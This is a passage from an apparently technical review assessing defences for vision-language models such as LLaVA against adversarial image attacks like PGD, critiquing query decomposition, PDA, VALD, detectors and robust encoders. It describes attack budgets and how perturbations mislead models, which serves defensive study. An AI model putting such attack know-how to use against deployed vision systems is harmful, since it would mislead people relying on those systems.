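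The effect of the easier task is clear in the ImageNet results. With query decomposition, LLaVA scored 58.52% on attacked images, twice its score on clean images with the plain prompt. Even under strong PGD, it scored 29.96%, slightly above that clean score. The attack can't have made the images easier to recognise, so the difference must come from how the researchers asked the question and scored the answer.

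Zhang and colleagues measured how much a short list of candidate classes helps on its own, without existence questions or descriptions. They put the list in one ordinary prompt and asked the model to choose a class. As in the test of query decomposition, they drew the classes at random and always included the right one. The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and for CLIP.

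| Classes on the list | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 92.3% | 99.2% |
| 20 | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 92.7% |

Without a list, the same LLaVA model scored 22.8%, so a list of 20 names added 59 points. Query decomposition added 63 points to the larger model's score, so the list alone could explain most of that gain. The comparison is approximate because Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the right class name. CLIP on its own scored 97.5% with 20 classes, higher than the 90.62% LLaVA reached with query decomposition.

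There is also good reason to expect existence questions to help. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of the smaller LLaVA model, and it identified the ImageNet class 77.1% of the time. The features therefore contained far more information about the class than the model's free answers showed. Supplying the class name in an existence question may help the model use that information. But an ordinary prompt that lists the class names also supplies it, and we can't tell from Cui and colleagues' experiment which works better.

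The plain prompt also didn't indicate how specific LLaVA's answer should be. "Dog" is a correct answer for a photograph of a terrier, but the ImageNet label closest to "dog" may be another breed. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, included a few sample answers in the prompt to address this. When they matched free answers to the closest label, a later model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 62.00%. It scored only 43.40% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes, partly because it often gave a name that wasn't on the list. Matching those answers to the closest label raised the score to 52.66%. So a list doesn't always help, and the benefit in the 20-class test may depend on the list being short.

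### How a random list can hide an attack

A short random list also protects against attacks, because it often leaves out the classes that the attack has pushed above the right one. Suppose that r wrong classes outrank the right class on a full list of N classes. If the user draws a shorter list of k classes, made up of the right class and k − 1 others chosen at random, the right class wins when none of those r classes is on it. The probability of this is

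C(N − 1 − r, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table gives the result for lists of 20.

| Wrong classes ranked above the right one | Right class wins, COCO (N = 80) | Right class wins, ImageNet (N = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 98% |
| 4 | 32% | 93% |
| 10 | 5% | 82% |
| 32 | under 0.1% | 54% |

If an attack moved the right class from first to second place on every ImageNet image, the same model on the same attacked images would have 0% accuracy with the full list of classes and 98% with random lists of 20.

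This effect could explain the whole gain under normal PGD. On COCO, LLaVA's replies to the plain prompt were wrong for 51.75% of the attacked images. If four wrong labels matched each of these replies more closely than the right one did, matching the same replies to random lists of 20 labels would correct 32% of the errors and raise accuracy from 48.25% to about 65.0%. Query decomposition scored 65.30%. On ImageNet, if 32 wrong labels were closer for each wrong reply, the same method would raise accuracy from 10.34% to about 58.4%. Query decomposition scored 58.52%.

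The numbers 4 and 32 are chosen to fit the results, and Cui and colleagues don't report how many labels matched more closely than the right one. The calculation therefore shows that the gain could have appeared even if existence questions and descriptions had no effect, but it doesn't prove that the shorter list caused the gain.

Random lists are also easy because they contain few classes that look alike. Kisel and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o four options for each of 625 clean ImageNet images. It scored 99.62% when the three wrong options were random, and 90.66% when they were classes that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 classes, it scored 74.69%. A list of 20 similar animals would be a much harder test of query decomposition than 20 random classes, with or without an attack.

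### Images with more than one right answer

An existence question asks whether something is present, while the plain prompt asks for the main object, so the two can have different answers. *HashNet* (2017) explains that a COCO image can have labels from several of the 80 categories. If a photograph shows a person walking a dog, the right answer is yes whether the question is about a person or a dog, but the method has to pick one label. Cui and colleagues don't explain which label they counted as correct in such cases. A given second object would be on about a quarter of the random lists of 20 classes and on every list of all 80.

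ImageNet gives each image one label, but many of its images show several things. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 images from 625 classes. The annotators found more than one valid label for 37.9% of the images and did not accept the original label for about 14%. In the 20-class test, LLaVA picked the original label for 90.62% of images. That test used a different set of images, but LLaVA probably chose some wrong labels because nothing else on the list was closer.

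### The missing ablation

Cui and colleagues report no experiment that removes one part of query decomposition at a time (an ablation) to see how much each part contributes. Compared with the plain prompt, the method uses a shorter list, adds descriptions, asks yes-or-no questions instead of an open question, and scores logits instead of matching text. Any of these changes could have raised accuracy.

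Their explanation emphasises the descriptions, which they think may help the model make sense of a damaged image. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, presents this as an established effect of query decomposition. The experiment can't establish it, because every existence question came with a description.

The simplest missing test would match LLaVA's existing replies to the plain prompt against the same 20 labels that query decomposition used for each image. This would need no new runs of the model. Any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from something other than the length of the list. A second test would put the 20 names in one ordinary prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did with clean images, but use attacked images. If this worked as well as 20 separate questions, there would be little reason to do the extra runs.

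Removing the descriptions from the existence questions would show whether they matter. Swapping them between classes would be more informative, because it would separate the effect of accurate information from the effect of a longer prompt. If LLaVA did equally well when the question about sheep came with a description of a bench, the descriptions could not be helping it match features.

Cui and colleagues ran the experiment to see whether query decomposition might work at all, and they call the method only "a viable starting point that opens the door to future work". They report its results for LLaVA alone, although they tested three models elsewhere in the paper. BLIP2-T5 and InstructBLIP would have been a useful check, because both seemed to follow the prompt instead of the image under strong attacks. If these models did the same with existence questions, they would answer yes for every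 class, and the predicted class would depend on the wording of the descriptions.

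## Does it help to rephrase the question, split it and combine the answers?

Query decomposition needs a list of classes, so it can't help with a question such as "Is it daylight in this picture?" Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) proposed a broader defence, Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation (PDA). A language model rewords the user's question and splits it into smaller ones. The VLM answers those, and a language model or a vote combines the answers.

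PDA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack by 19 to 32 percentage points on two benchmarks. But on one of them, the model probably had only two answers to choose from, and a variant that skipped the splitting and used less computation scored just as well.

### The three steps

In the main tests, the full version of PDA works as follows:

1. **Paraphrase.** GPT-4.1-mini, which receives only text, writes five versions of the user's question.
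2. **Decompose.** It splits each version into three "atomic" questions. Each one concerns a single visible fact, such as an object, a colour, a number or a position.
3. **Aggregate.** The VLM answers all 15 questions. GPT-4.1-mini turns each set of three answers into one, which leaves five answers, and the most common of these wins.

The language model never receives the image, because an attack on the image could otherwise affect the questions it writes. Because PDA only counts answers, it doesn't need logits and can run on a commercial model that returns only text.

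In the prompt that Xu and colleagues wrote for the second step, the example is "Is this rice noodle soup?", which becomes four questions.

| Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Are thin noodle strands visible? | Yes or no |
| What noodle texture appears? | Translucent, opaque or other |
| Is liquid broth present? | Yes or no |
| What color are the noodles? | A short phrase |

The example also includes a rule for combining the answers: the dish is probably rice noodle soup if it has thin strands, a translucent texture and broth. The rule does not use the colour.

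Query decomposition would ask whether the image contains rice noodle soup, then ask the same about every other dish on the list. In this example, PDA asks four questions about the parts and attributes of one dish, and only two of them are yes-or-no. PDA's prompt also instructs the language model to avoid naming objects, for example by writing "long-necked animal" instead of "giraffe", whereas an existence question names the object.

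Splitting a question can also add errors. If the VLM answers each of three questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. A rule that requires a yes to all three would then miss more than a quarter of real rice noodle soups. Splitting therefore helps only if the VLM answers the small questions much more reliably under attack than the original one. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the language model not to depend too much on any single answer.

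The examples Xu and colleagues published don't always follow their method. In the figure for the soup question, they asked the VLM for cues that the dish was rice noodle soup, then for cues that it was not, and then which side was more reasonable. The VLM produced an argument for each side. In another example, they paraphrased "Is this a creamy soup?" as questions about whether the soup is smooth, thick or rich, which changes the meaning. The change did no harm in this case, because the answer to the original was no and the VLM answered no to all three paraphrases.

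### Results under ordinary PGD

The table shows results for full PDA on LLaVA-1.5 under PGD with a budget of 2/255. The caption scores are CLIPScores, which measure how closely a generated caption matches the reference description.

| Model and task | Clean | Clean, PDA | PGD | PGD, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, VQA-v2 | 86.2% | 87.1% | 44.5% | 75.4% |
| 7B, ImageNet-D | 62.5% | 75.8% | 24.8% | 57.0% |
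| 7B, COCO captions | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.753 | 0.774 |
| 13B, VQA-v2 | 88.6% | 87.9% | 59.3% | 78.7% |
| 13B, ImageNet-D | 64.6% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 56.6% |
| 13B, COCO captions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 0.778 |

The VQA-v2 results are the best evidence for PDA. It recovered about three quarters of the accuracy the smaller model lost to the attack, and about two thirds of what the larger model lost. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points for one model and fell by 0.7 for the other, but these changes are probably noise. On captioning, PDA recovered only a fifth of the loss.

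PDA also scored higher on attacked VQA-v2 images than two retrained encoders, TeCoA and FARE. FARE's training keeps the encoder's output for an attacked image close to its output for the original. But on ImageNet-D with the larger model, both retrained encoders scored higher than PDA (61.1% and 62.5%, against 56.6%).

The attack seems to have been weak. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of PGD steps, but the undefended model still scored 42% on VQA-v2 when they doubled the budget to 4/255. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 0.0 for undefended LLaVA-1.5 on the same dataset and budget. A weak attack leaves more evidence in the image for any defence to recover.

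Xu and colleagues also don't report results for yes-or-no questions separately from those for open questions, which are much harder to guess. All four VQA-v2 examples printed in their paper are yes-or-no questions.

### ImageNet-D probably offers only two answers

*ImageNet-D* (2024) introduced 4,835 difficult images, made with an image generator, that show everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. Each image was kept because several existing models had misclassified it. The test for VLMs asks for the main object and offers two names, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ranks highest. LLaVA-1.5 13B chose correctly 71.95% of the time.

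Xu and colleagues don't state how many options they gave. All five of their printed ImageNet-D examples offer two, such as "wok, strainer", so they probably followed the benchmark's usual procedure. In that case, random guessing would score 50%.

PDA's 57.0% under attack is then 7 points above chance. A model would get the same score if it recognised the object in 14% of the images and guessed at random for the rest. On clean images, PDA scored 25.8 points above chance with the smaller model, so the attack removed almost three quarters of that advantage. With the larger model, it removed more than three quarters.

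The undefended score of 24.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that the attack pushed the model towards the wrong option. PDA added 32 points, but guessing without using the image would have added 25.

The order of the options is another problem. The correct name comes first in the benchmark's standard prompt and in all five examples from Xu and colleagues. Their reworded questions label the options A and B, and in one prompt they tell the language model to keep the correct option first. A model biased towards A would score higher without using the image. This could explain part of PDA's surprisingly large gain on clean images, from 62.5% to 75.8%. Swapping the options in half of the questions would show how much of the gain comes from their order.

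### Variants that skip the splitting

Xu and colleagues tested three cheaper variants, all of which use five paraphrases and leave out decomposition:

- In PDA-RJV (reason, judge, vote), the VLM answers each paraphrase and gives a short reason. The language model judges each answer separately, and a vote decides.
- In PDA-RDA (reason, direct, aggregate), the language model reads all five answers and reasons at once and gives the final answer.
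- In PDA-PV (paraphrase, vote), the VLM answers five paraphrases without giving reasons, and the majority wins. These paraphrases can change the wording more freely, for example from "t-shirt or jeans" to "upper wear or lower wear".

The table gives accuracy under attack for four VLMs.

| Model and task | No defence | PDA-RJV | PDA-RDA | PDA-PV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, VQA-v2 | 47.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% | 58.4% |
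| DeepSeek-VL 1.3B, VQA-v2 | 59.0% | 63.8% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| InternVL3 2B, VQA-v2 | 69.6% | 76.0% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| Ovis2 4B, VQA-v2 | 88.0% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, ImageNet-D | 26.8% | 49.0% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 1.3B, ImageNet-D | 46.4% | 53.4% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| InternVL3 2B, ImageNet-D | 25.8% | 39.4% | 34.0% | 31.4% |
| Ovis2 4B, ImageNet-D | 39.6% | 53.2% | 48.4% | 56.4% |

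On VQA-v2, PDA-RJV raised LLaVA's accuracy by 18 points without splitting the question. Full PDA raised it by 31 points in the main test, where the undefended score was slightly lower. Splitting may account for the difference, but full PDA also asks 15 questions instead of five. Asking 15 unsplit paraphrases would separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues tried up to nine paraphrases on ImageNet-D and found no consistent benefit, but they don't report that test for VQA-v2. They write that full PDA had the best VQA-v2 results for LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL, while an unsplit variant did best for InternVL3 and Ovis2.

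On ImageNet-D, splitting the question did not improve LLaVA's score. PDA-PV scored 57.0%, the same as full PDA, with a third of the questions. All three variants left InternVL3 well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. PDA-PV's 70.2% with DeepSeek-VL is the only score in the table far above chance on this benchmark.

Small differences in the table mean little. Every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 questions, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points. PDA-RJV with LLaVA scored 49.0% on ImageNet-D in this table and 53.2% in another test that also used five paraphrases.

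The choice of language model can matter more than the choice of variant. When Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for the text-only steps, Ovis2 scored 61.2% on attacked VQA-v2 images, 27 percentage points lower than with no defence. Ovis2 answered most of these questions correctly without the defence, so the added steps caused most of the errors.

A language model could also raise the score by guessing, since the answers to some VQA-v2 questions are predictable without the image. Xu and colleagues report no control in which the model combined answers about a blank or unrelated image.

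### Which questions benefit from splitting

There is some independent evidence that models' answers to simple questions hold up better under attack. Banerjee and Saifuddin's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) compared questions about single objects with questions about how objects relate to each other. The attack targeted the image encoder's output for each square of the image, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It didn't use any question, so both kinds of question were tested on the same altered image.

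Across six models and four benchmarks, accuracy often fell more on the relational questions, although the pattern varied. In one example, LLaVA still correctly answered that a photograph contained no cherries or peaches, but was wrong about whether a biscuit was to the left of a banana. A control test with random noise indicated that the gap came from the attack rather than from image damage in general.

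Splitting the question might therefore help when the answer follows from which objects are present. It is less useful for the biscuit example, because at least one of the smaller questions must still be about position.

### Voting and longer reasoning

Combining answers doesn't help if most of them are wrong. If a model has a 45% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of five independent answers will be right only 41% of the time. For PDA to work, the VLM has to answer the new questions more accurately than it answered the original.

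Results for simpler methods are consistent with this. Self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and takes a vote, raised LLaVA's VQA-v2 accuracy under attack from 45% to 49%. SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes to the prompt and takes a vote, reached 45.4% at best. SemanticSmooth, a similar method that uses ten paraphrases, reached 45.2%.

The last two results conflict with the large gains that Bhagwatkar and colleagues got from similar changes to the prompt. The PGD attack here may have been fitted less closely to the original prompt than theirs was, in which case small changes of wording would disrupt it less.

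The table compares PDA with other methods that need no retraining, under the same PGD attack. JPEG compression discards fine detail from the image, and random augmentation makes small random changes to it. LLaVA-CoT has the model reason step by step before it answers.

| Defence | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% |
| Self-consistency | 32% | 49% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 53% | 51% |
| JPEG compression | 51% | 68% |
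| Random augmentation | 55% | 70% |
| PDA | 57% | 75% |
| JPEG compression and PDA | 61% | 77% |
| Random augmentation and PDA | 67% | 80% |

Compressing the image gave about three quarters of PDA's gain on VQA-v2 without any extra questions, and random augmentation gave slightly more. On ImageNet-D, random augmentation came within 2 points of PDA, a difference too small to matter. Combining PDA with random augmentation did best on both benchmarks, so rewording seems to correct some errors that changing the image does not.

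Longer reasoning has also done little for other models with ordinary encoders. McDonald and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which transferred adversarial images fooled o1-v, a reasoning model from OpenAI, 46% of the time, and still 39% with the longest reasoning tested. In their own experiments, InternVL 3.5 gained little from more reasoning with its original encoder, but much more once they had retrained the encoder to resist attacks. They conclude that extra computation helps most when the model can already partly interpret attacked images. PDA might likewise work better with a retrained encoder, but Xu and colleagues compare the two approaches without combining them.

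### Tests on commercial models

Xu and colleagues also made adversarial images with PGD on LLaVA and sent them to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

| Model | ImageNet-D | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2 | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 76% | 81% | 90% |
| Claude | 61% | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini | 67% | 72% | 76% | 86% |

PDA improved every score by 5 to 10 points, but these may not be gains in robustness. The researchers give no clean scores for the three models, so it isn't clear that the attack had lowered their accuracy. PDA might simply improve answers to ordinary questions. On clean ImageNet-D images, it raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13 to 15 points, which is more than it added for any of these models on attacked images.

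### Running time

Xu and colleagues timed each version on ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5 13B and a single RTX A6000 graphics card.

| Version | Questions to the VLM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 4.5 |
| PDA-PV | 5 | 5.5 |
| PDA-RDA | 5 | 6.0 |
| PDA-RJV | 5 | 10.5 |
| Full PDA | 15 | 15.5 |

Full PDA took 3.4 times as long as the undefended model. PDA-PV added only a second, and it matched full PDA on this benchmark with the smaller LLaVA. The computation PDA needs also doesn't grow with the number of classes, whereas query decomposition would need 1,000 questions per image to cover every ImageNet class.

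### Using many prompts to detect an attack

Some methods give a model extra prompts only to detect adversarial images. *PIP* (2024) asks a VLM a randomly chosen yes-or-no question unrelated to the user's request. It ignores the answer and examines the model's attention pattern, which records how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. These patterns differed enough between clean and adversarial images for a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart.

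*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP and related models. Its detector measures how well an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts, then summarises the pattern in 43 numbers for a small neural network to classify. For PGD attacks on one set of small photographs, the detector scored an attacked image higher than a clean one about 99% of the time. That fell to 82% in a separate comparison where the attack also targeted the detector. Neither method recovers the right answer, so the user still has to reject the image or use another defence.

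### Changing the image instead of the question

VALD, which Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, developed for image captions, keeps the question the same and varies the image. It has four stages:

1. It makes ten slightly altered copies of the image by cropping, blurring, masking pixels or applying JPEG compression. If the encoder's output barely changes, VALD treats the image as clean and returns the VLM's ordinary caption.
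2. Otherwise, the VLM captions the original and all ten copies, using the same prompt each time.
3. VALD compares the meanings of the 11 captions. If they agree closely enough, it returns the caption of the original.
4. If they don't, a language model that receives only the captions merges them into one. It keeps details that recur and drops those that appear only once or twice.

Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD against three attacks on 1,000 COCO photographs, scoring captions by how close their meaning was to human-written ones. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, the most damaging attack cut the score from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD brought it back to 0.716. Against the other two attacks, VALD raised the score from 0.440 to 0.701 and from 0.360 to 0.673. On clean photographs, VALD left the score almost unchanged, at 0.723.

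Most of this gain came from varying the image. With the same altered copies, picking one caption at random from the majority group instead of merging lowered the score under the most damaging attack by only 0.013, to 0.703. The researchers also tried more specific prompts, such as asking for a list of the main objects, but these tended to produce shorter and less descriptive captions.

VALD's first stage clears about 95% of clean images, which then take 1.9 seconds each, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence. An image that goes through all four stages takes 22.9 seconds. PDA applies all its steps to every image.

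These scores can't be compared directly with PDA's, because the tasks and attacks were different. But PDA helped much less with captions in its own tests, and its results on the other tasks improved when Xu and colleagues also changed the image.

Both methods fail when most of the answers share the same error. Kadvil and colleagues give the example of a noisy photograph of two motorcycles. The VLM counted three in most of the altered copies, so the merged caption also had three. Shared errors are harder to avoid in PDA with a model such as LLaVA, because all 15 answers depend on the same damaged visual tokens, whereas the altered copies give the VLM different ones.

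## What do existence questions cost on clean images?

Most images that people give a VLM are unaltered, so a defence that is always on has to work on those too. Query decomposition could lower accuracy if the yes-or-no format makes the model misname ordinary photographs. It also rules out open-ended answers, because someone has to list the classes in advance, and it needs more computation, because the model answers one question per class. Cui and colleagues reported higher clean accuracy with query decomposition than with the plain prompt, but their list of 20 classes made the task easier, so that result doesn't show how the format itself affects accuracy.

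### Errors on single questions

*Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists POPE scores between 84.6 and 89.3 for five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Some of the models' apparent errors are mistakes in POPE's answers. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein relabelled all 500 photographs by consensus between two people. Where POPE's answer was yes, the object was absent in 9.3% of cases and the right answer was unclear in another 13.8%. Where POPE's answer was no, the answer was wrong in 1.7% of cases and unclear in another 4.3%. In one photograph the "motorcycle" was a scooter, and in others the original annotators had missed people in the background.

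A model that answered every clear question correctly would therefore differ from POPE's labels on 5.5% of all questions. If it also differed on half of the unclear ones, it would score about 90%, less than a point above the best of the five models, which leaves little room to measure improvement on POPE.

Some newer models lean slightly towards no, rather than having a yes-bias. With the corrected labels, the right answer is yes for 43% of the questions. The 17 open models that Neuhaus and Hein tested answered yes to between 39.5% and 54.9% of them.

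### From one question to twenty

Small error rates add up when a model is asked about many classes. Suppose a photograph shows one of 20 classes, and each question about the 19 absent classes has a 10% chance of a false yes. If the errors are independent, the chance of avoiding any false yes is 0.9^19, or about 13%. With 79 absent classes, it falls to 0.02%. With 999 absent classes, it is only 37% even if the false-yes rate is 0.1%.

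Ranking by confidence avoids most of this problem, because a false yes does no harm if the right class scores higher. POPE results allow a rough estimate of how much it helps. The estimate assumes that a model's scores for present and absent objects follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the model outputs yes above a fixed score. The rates of true and false yeses then determine the distance between the curves, which determines how often one present class would outscore 19 absent ones.

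This calculation uses Neuhaus and Hein's corrected results for InternVL2.5-26B, which tends to answer yes, and PaliGemma2-3B, which tends to answer no. The last two columns are estimates for a list of 20 classes.

| Model and type of absent object | Present objects found | False yes | Right class is the only yes | Right class ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, random | 99% | 6.9% | 26% | 96% |
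| InternVL2.5-26B, often seen together | 99% | 21.2% | 1% | 87% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, random | 90% | 1.8% | 64% | 91% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, often seen together | 90% | 3.8% | 43% | 86% |

If the method required exactly one yes, PaliGemma2-3B would do far better than InternVL2.5-26B. With ranking, the two are close, because a general bias towards yes doesn't change the order. The estimates depend on the shape of the curves and on errors being independent. If false yeses cluster in a few confusing photographs, the figures in the single-yes column are too low.

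### Where ranking fails

Ranking works less well when an absent class looks like the right one. Correcting the labels raised InternVL2.5-26B's false yeses on the random version of POPE from 60 to 111, mainly because it changed the correct answer to about 140 questions from yes to no. Many of these questions were about look-alikes, such as the scooter. The model must have answered yes to at least 51 of the 140, or more than a third, compared with 4% for the absent objects POPE had picked at random. These look-alikes had also fooled the human annotators, so they are harder than most.

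A second difficulty is that some biases depend on the scene. InternVL2.5-26B gave about three times as many false "yes" answers for objects that tend to appear alongside those in the photograph as for random objects. Measuring a class's bias by asking each question without an image would miss this, since the bias appears only when the model is also given a scene.

Ranking also can't separate the main object from others in the image. Every photograph in POPE shows at least three labelled objects, so the correct answer to at least three existence questions is usually yes. Asking whether the dog is the main object might help, but that is harder to answer than whether there is a dog.

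### The same task in different formats

The best way to isolate the effect of the question format is to give a model the same images and classes and change only how it has to answer. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) does this with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The wrong options were the three species that an image-text matching model scored as most similar to the photograph.

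The model was right about 65.5% of the time when it chose among four species in one multiple-choice question. It scored 51.7% when asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the same four, and 22.0% when given no options.

The 14-point drop overstates how much query decomposition reduces accuracy on clean images, because an answer counted only if the model output "yes" exactly once. If four independent answers were each right 85% of the time, all four would be right only 52% of the time. Ranking could have recovered some of the cases with no "yes" or more than one.

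Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, did rank the classes. They asked whether each class's description matched the image and chose the class with the highest probability of "Yes", which is almost the same procedure as query decomposition. They compared it with two alternatives:

- In repeated multiple choice, the model picks from five descriptions, and the winner goes into the next round with four new ones until none are left.
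- In the all-at-once version, one prompt contains every description.

Here are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results when the descriptions included the class names.

| Dataset | Classes | Yes-or-no, ranked | Repeated multiple choice | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 200 | 53.8% | 53.0% | 15.2% |
| Dogs | 120 | 58.0% | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Cars | 196 | 75.7% | 65.9% | 31.6% |
| Aircraft | 102 | 49.1% | 52.9% | 40.0% |
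| Food | 101 | 67.9% | 67.1% | 51.5% |

Ranked yes-or-no questions did best on four of the five datasets, though the leads on birds and food are too small to matter. Across four models and five datasets, yes-or-no questions scored higher than repeated multiple choice in 15 of 20 comparisons with class names, and in 9 of 20 without them. Atabuzzaman and colleagues' results therefore don't support their claim that repeated multiple choice consistently beat yes-or-no questions.

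Adding class names to the descriptions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score with yes-or-no questions from 21.3% to 53.8% on birds and from 22.0% to 75.7% on cars. If the same holds for query decomposition, much of its clean accuracy may come from naming the class, and less from the description.

Putting the whole list in one prompt worked badly for the small model, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.5% on birds this way. A model that can handle a long list may gain little on clean images from separate yes-or-no questions. The study doesn't include GPT-4o's results with such questions, so this is unconfirmed.

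Other evidence suggests that closed questions make models use the image less. Fan and colleagues took open questions that a model had answered correctly and reworded them as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes, three models each got more than 15% of these questions wrong in at least one of the new formats.

That figure isn't a net loss of accuracy, because each question had two chances to fail and the test left out questions that the model got wrong in the open format but might have got right in another. Fan and colleagues also measured attention, meaning how heavily the model draws on each part of its input. The share on the relevant object fell from 19% with open questions to about 12% with yes-or-no questions. When they increased the attention on that object, accuracy on GQA rose by only about 1.3 points, so lost attention explains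 at most a small part of the errors.

### Answers that are not on the list

Query decomposition always returns a class from its list, even if none is right. Kisel and colleagues found that 4.3% of the ImageNet photographs they relabelled showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet has a class for albatrosses but none for seagulls, so a photograph of a seagull has no correct label, although a model could answer "seagull" to an open question.

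Models often answer with names that aren't on the list, even when told not to. With all 1,000 classes in the prompt, LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of all photographs, and for 42.5% of those with no correct class. For GPT-4o, the figures were 5.3% and 16.4%. The user can at least tell from such an answer that the list may not fit the image. With query decomposition, the user gets no such sign unless they also set a minimum score.

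Requiring a minimum score makes errors accumulate again. If InternVL2.5-26B gives a false yes 6.9% of the time, it would correctly reject all 20 classes for only 24% of photographs that show none of them, again assuming independent errors. A stricter minimum would reject more of these photographs, but it would also reject more photographs that do show a listed class.

A list does help when it is complete, though. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), every model lost between 12.0 and 27.7 points when it had to name the class instead of choosing it from a list. Part of the gap may come from correct descriptions that didn't use the dataset's terms. Requiring a list is a minor limitation for a farmer who knows which ten diseases affect a crop, but it removes most of a VLM's usefulness for someone who wants to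 know what is in an unfamiliar photograph.

### How the computation grows

Each existence question needs just one step of the language model, because the method reads only the scores for the first token of the answer. With enough hardware, the questions can run in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for one question, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

Reusing earlier results reduces the computation needed to ask several questions about the same image. The image encoder needs to run only once per image. In LLaVA, the language model's computation on the visual tokens can also be reused if the image comes before the question in the prompt. The model processes its input from left to right, so the question doesn't affect what it computes for the image.

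The table estimates how many tokens the language model must process for each length of list. It assumes 576 visual tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5, and 60 tokens of text for each question and description, so one question takes 636 tokens.

| Classes | Without reuse | With reuse | With reuse, compared with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12,720 | 1,776 | 2.8 times |
| 80 | 50,880 | 5,376 | 8.5 times |
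| 1,000 | 636,000 | 60,576 | 95 times |

The extra computation is modest for 20 classes but large for 1,000, even with reuse. Kisel and colleagues give a factor of 1,000 for a related method that scores every class name separately, which matches the figure for 1,000 classes without reuse.

Some models and defences have to repeat some of the image processing for each question. InstructBLIP has to recompute its visual tokens because they depend on the prompt. A defence that adds fresh random noise to the image for every question would need to rerun the encoder each time.

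Repeated multiple choice needs fewer runs: 5 for 20 classes, 20 for 80 and 250 for 1,000. But each round depends on the winner of the last, so the rounds can't run in parallel. PDA makes the same number of model calls for any number of classes. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the full version makes 22 calls to the text-only language model in addition to its 15 questions to the VLM.

One way to ask fewer questions when the list of classes is long would be to let CLIP pick the 20 most likely classes and ask the VLM only about those. This should reduce accuracy only slightly on clean images, since CLIP is a good classifier. It would be a poor choice against an attack on CLIP's encoder, which could push the right class off the shortlist before the VLM answered any questions.

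### What other defences cost

Retraining the encoder adds no computation when the model answers a question, but it usually lowers clean accuracy, as TeCoA did for CLIP. Malik and colleagues measured how newer encoders affect clean accuracy inside LLaVA. Sim-CLIP retrains CLIP's encoder in a similar way to FARE, while AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on adversarial images during its initial training on a very large set of images and captions.

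The question-answering scores below are averages over four datasets. The attack is the stronger version of APGD, with a budget of 8/255. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses objects or wrongly answers yes.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | POPE F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 0% | 86.4 |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 77.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 13.1% | 74.3 |
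| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 25.9% | 83.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 49.4% | 30.2% | 84.8 |

FARE lowered scores on clean images by 6 points for ordinary questions and 9 for existence questions. AdvXLCLIP-L lowered each by about 3 points and was nearly twice as robust, so a robust encoder doesn't have to reduce clean scores as much as the older ones do. The POPE column also matters for combining the two defences, because query decomposition with FARE would start from less reliable answers. Training LLaVA on attacked images without first replacing the encoder was worse than doing nothing, because clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% and the stronger attack still reduced accuracy to zero.

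Altering the image when the model is used tends to reduce clean accuracy less. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise largely preserved LLaVA's scores on clean images. The noise changed the encoder's output much more for adversarial images than for clean ones, so it could disrupt an attack without changing what the model recognised in a clean image.

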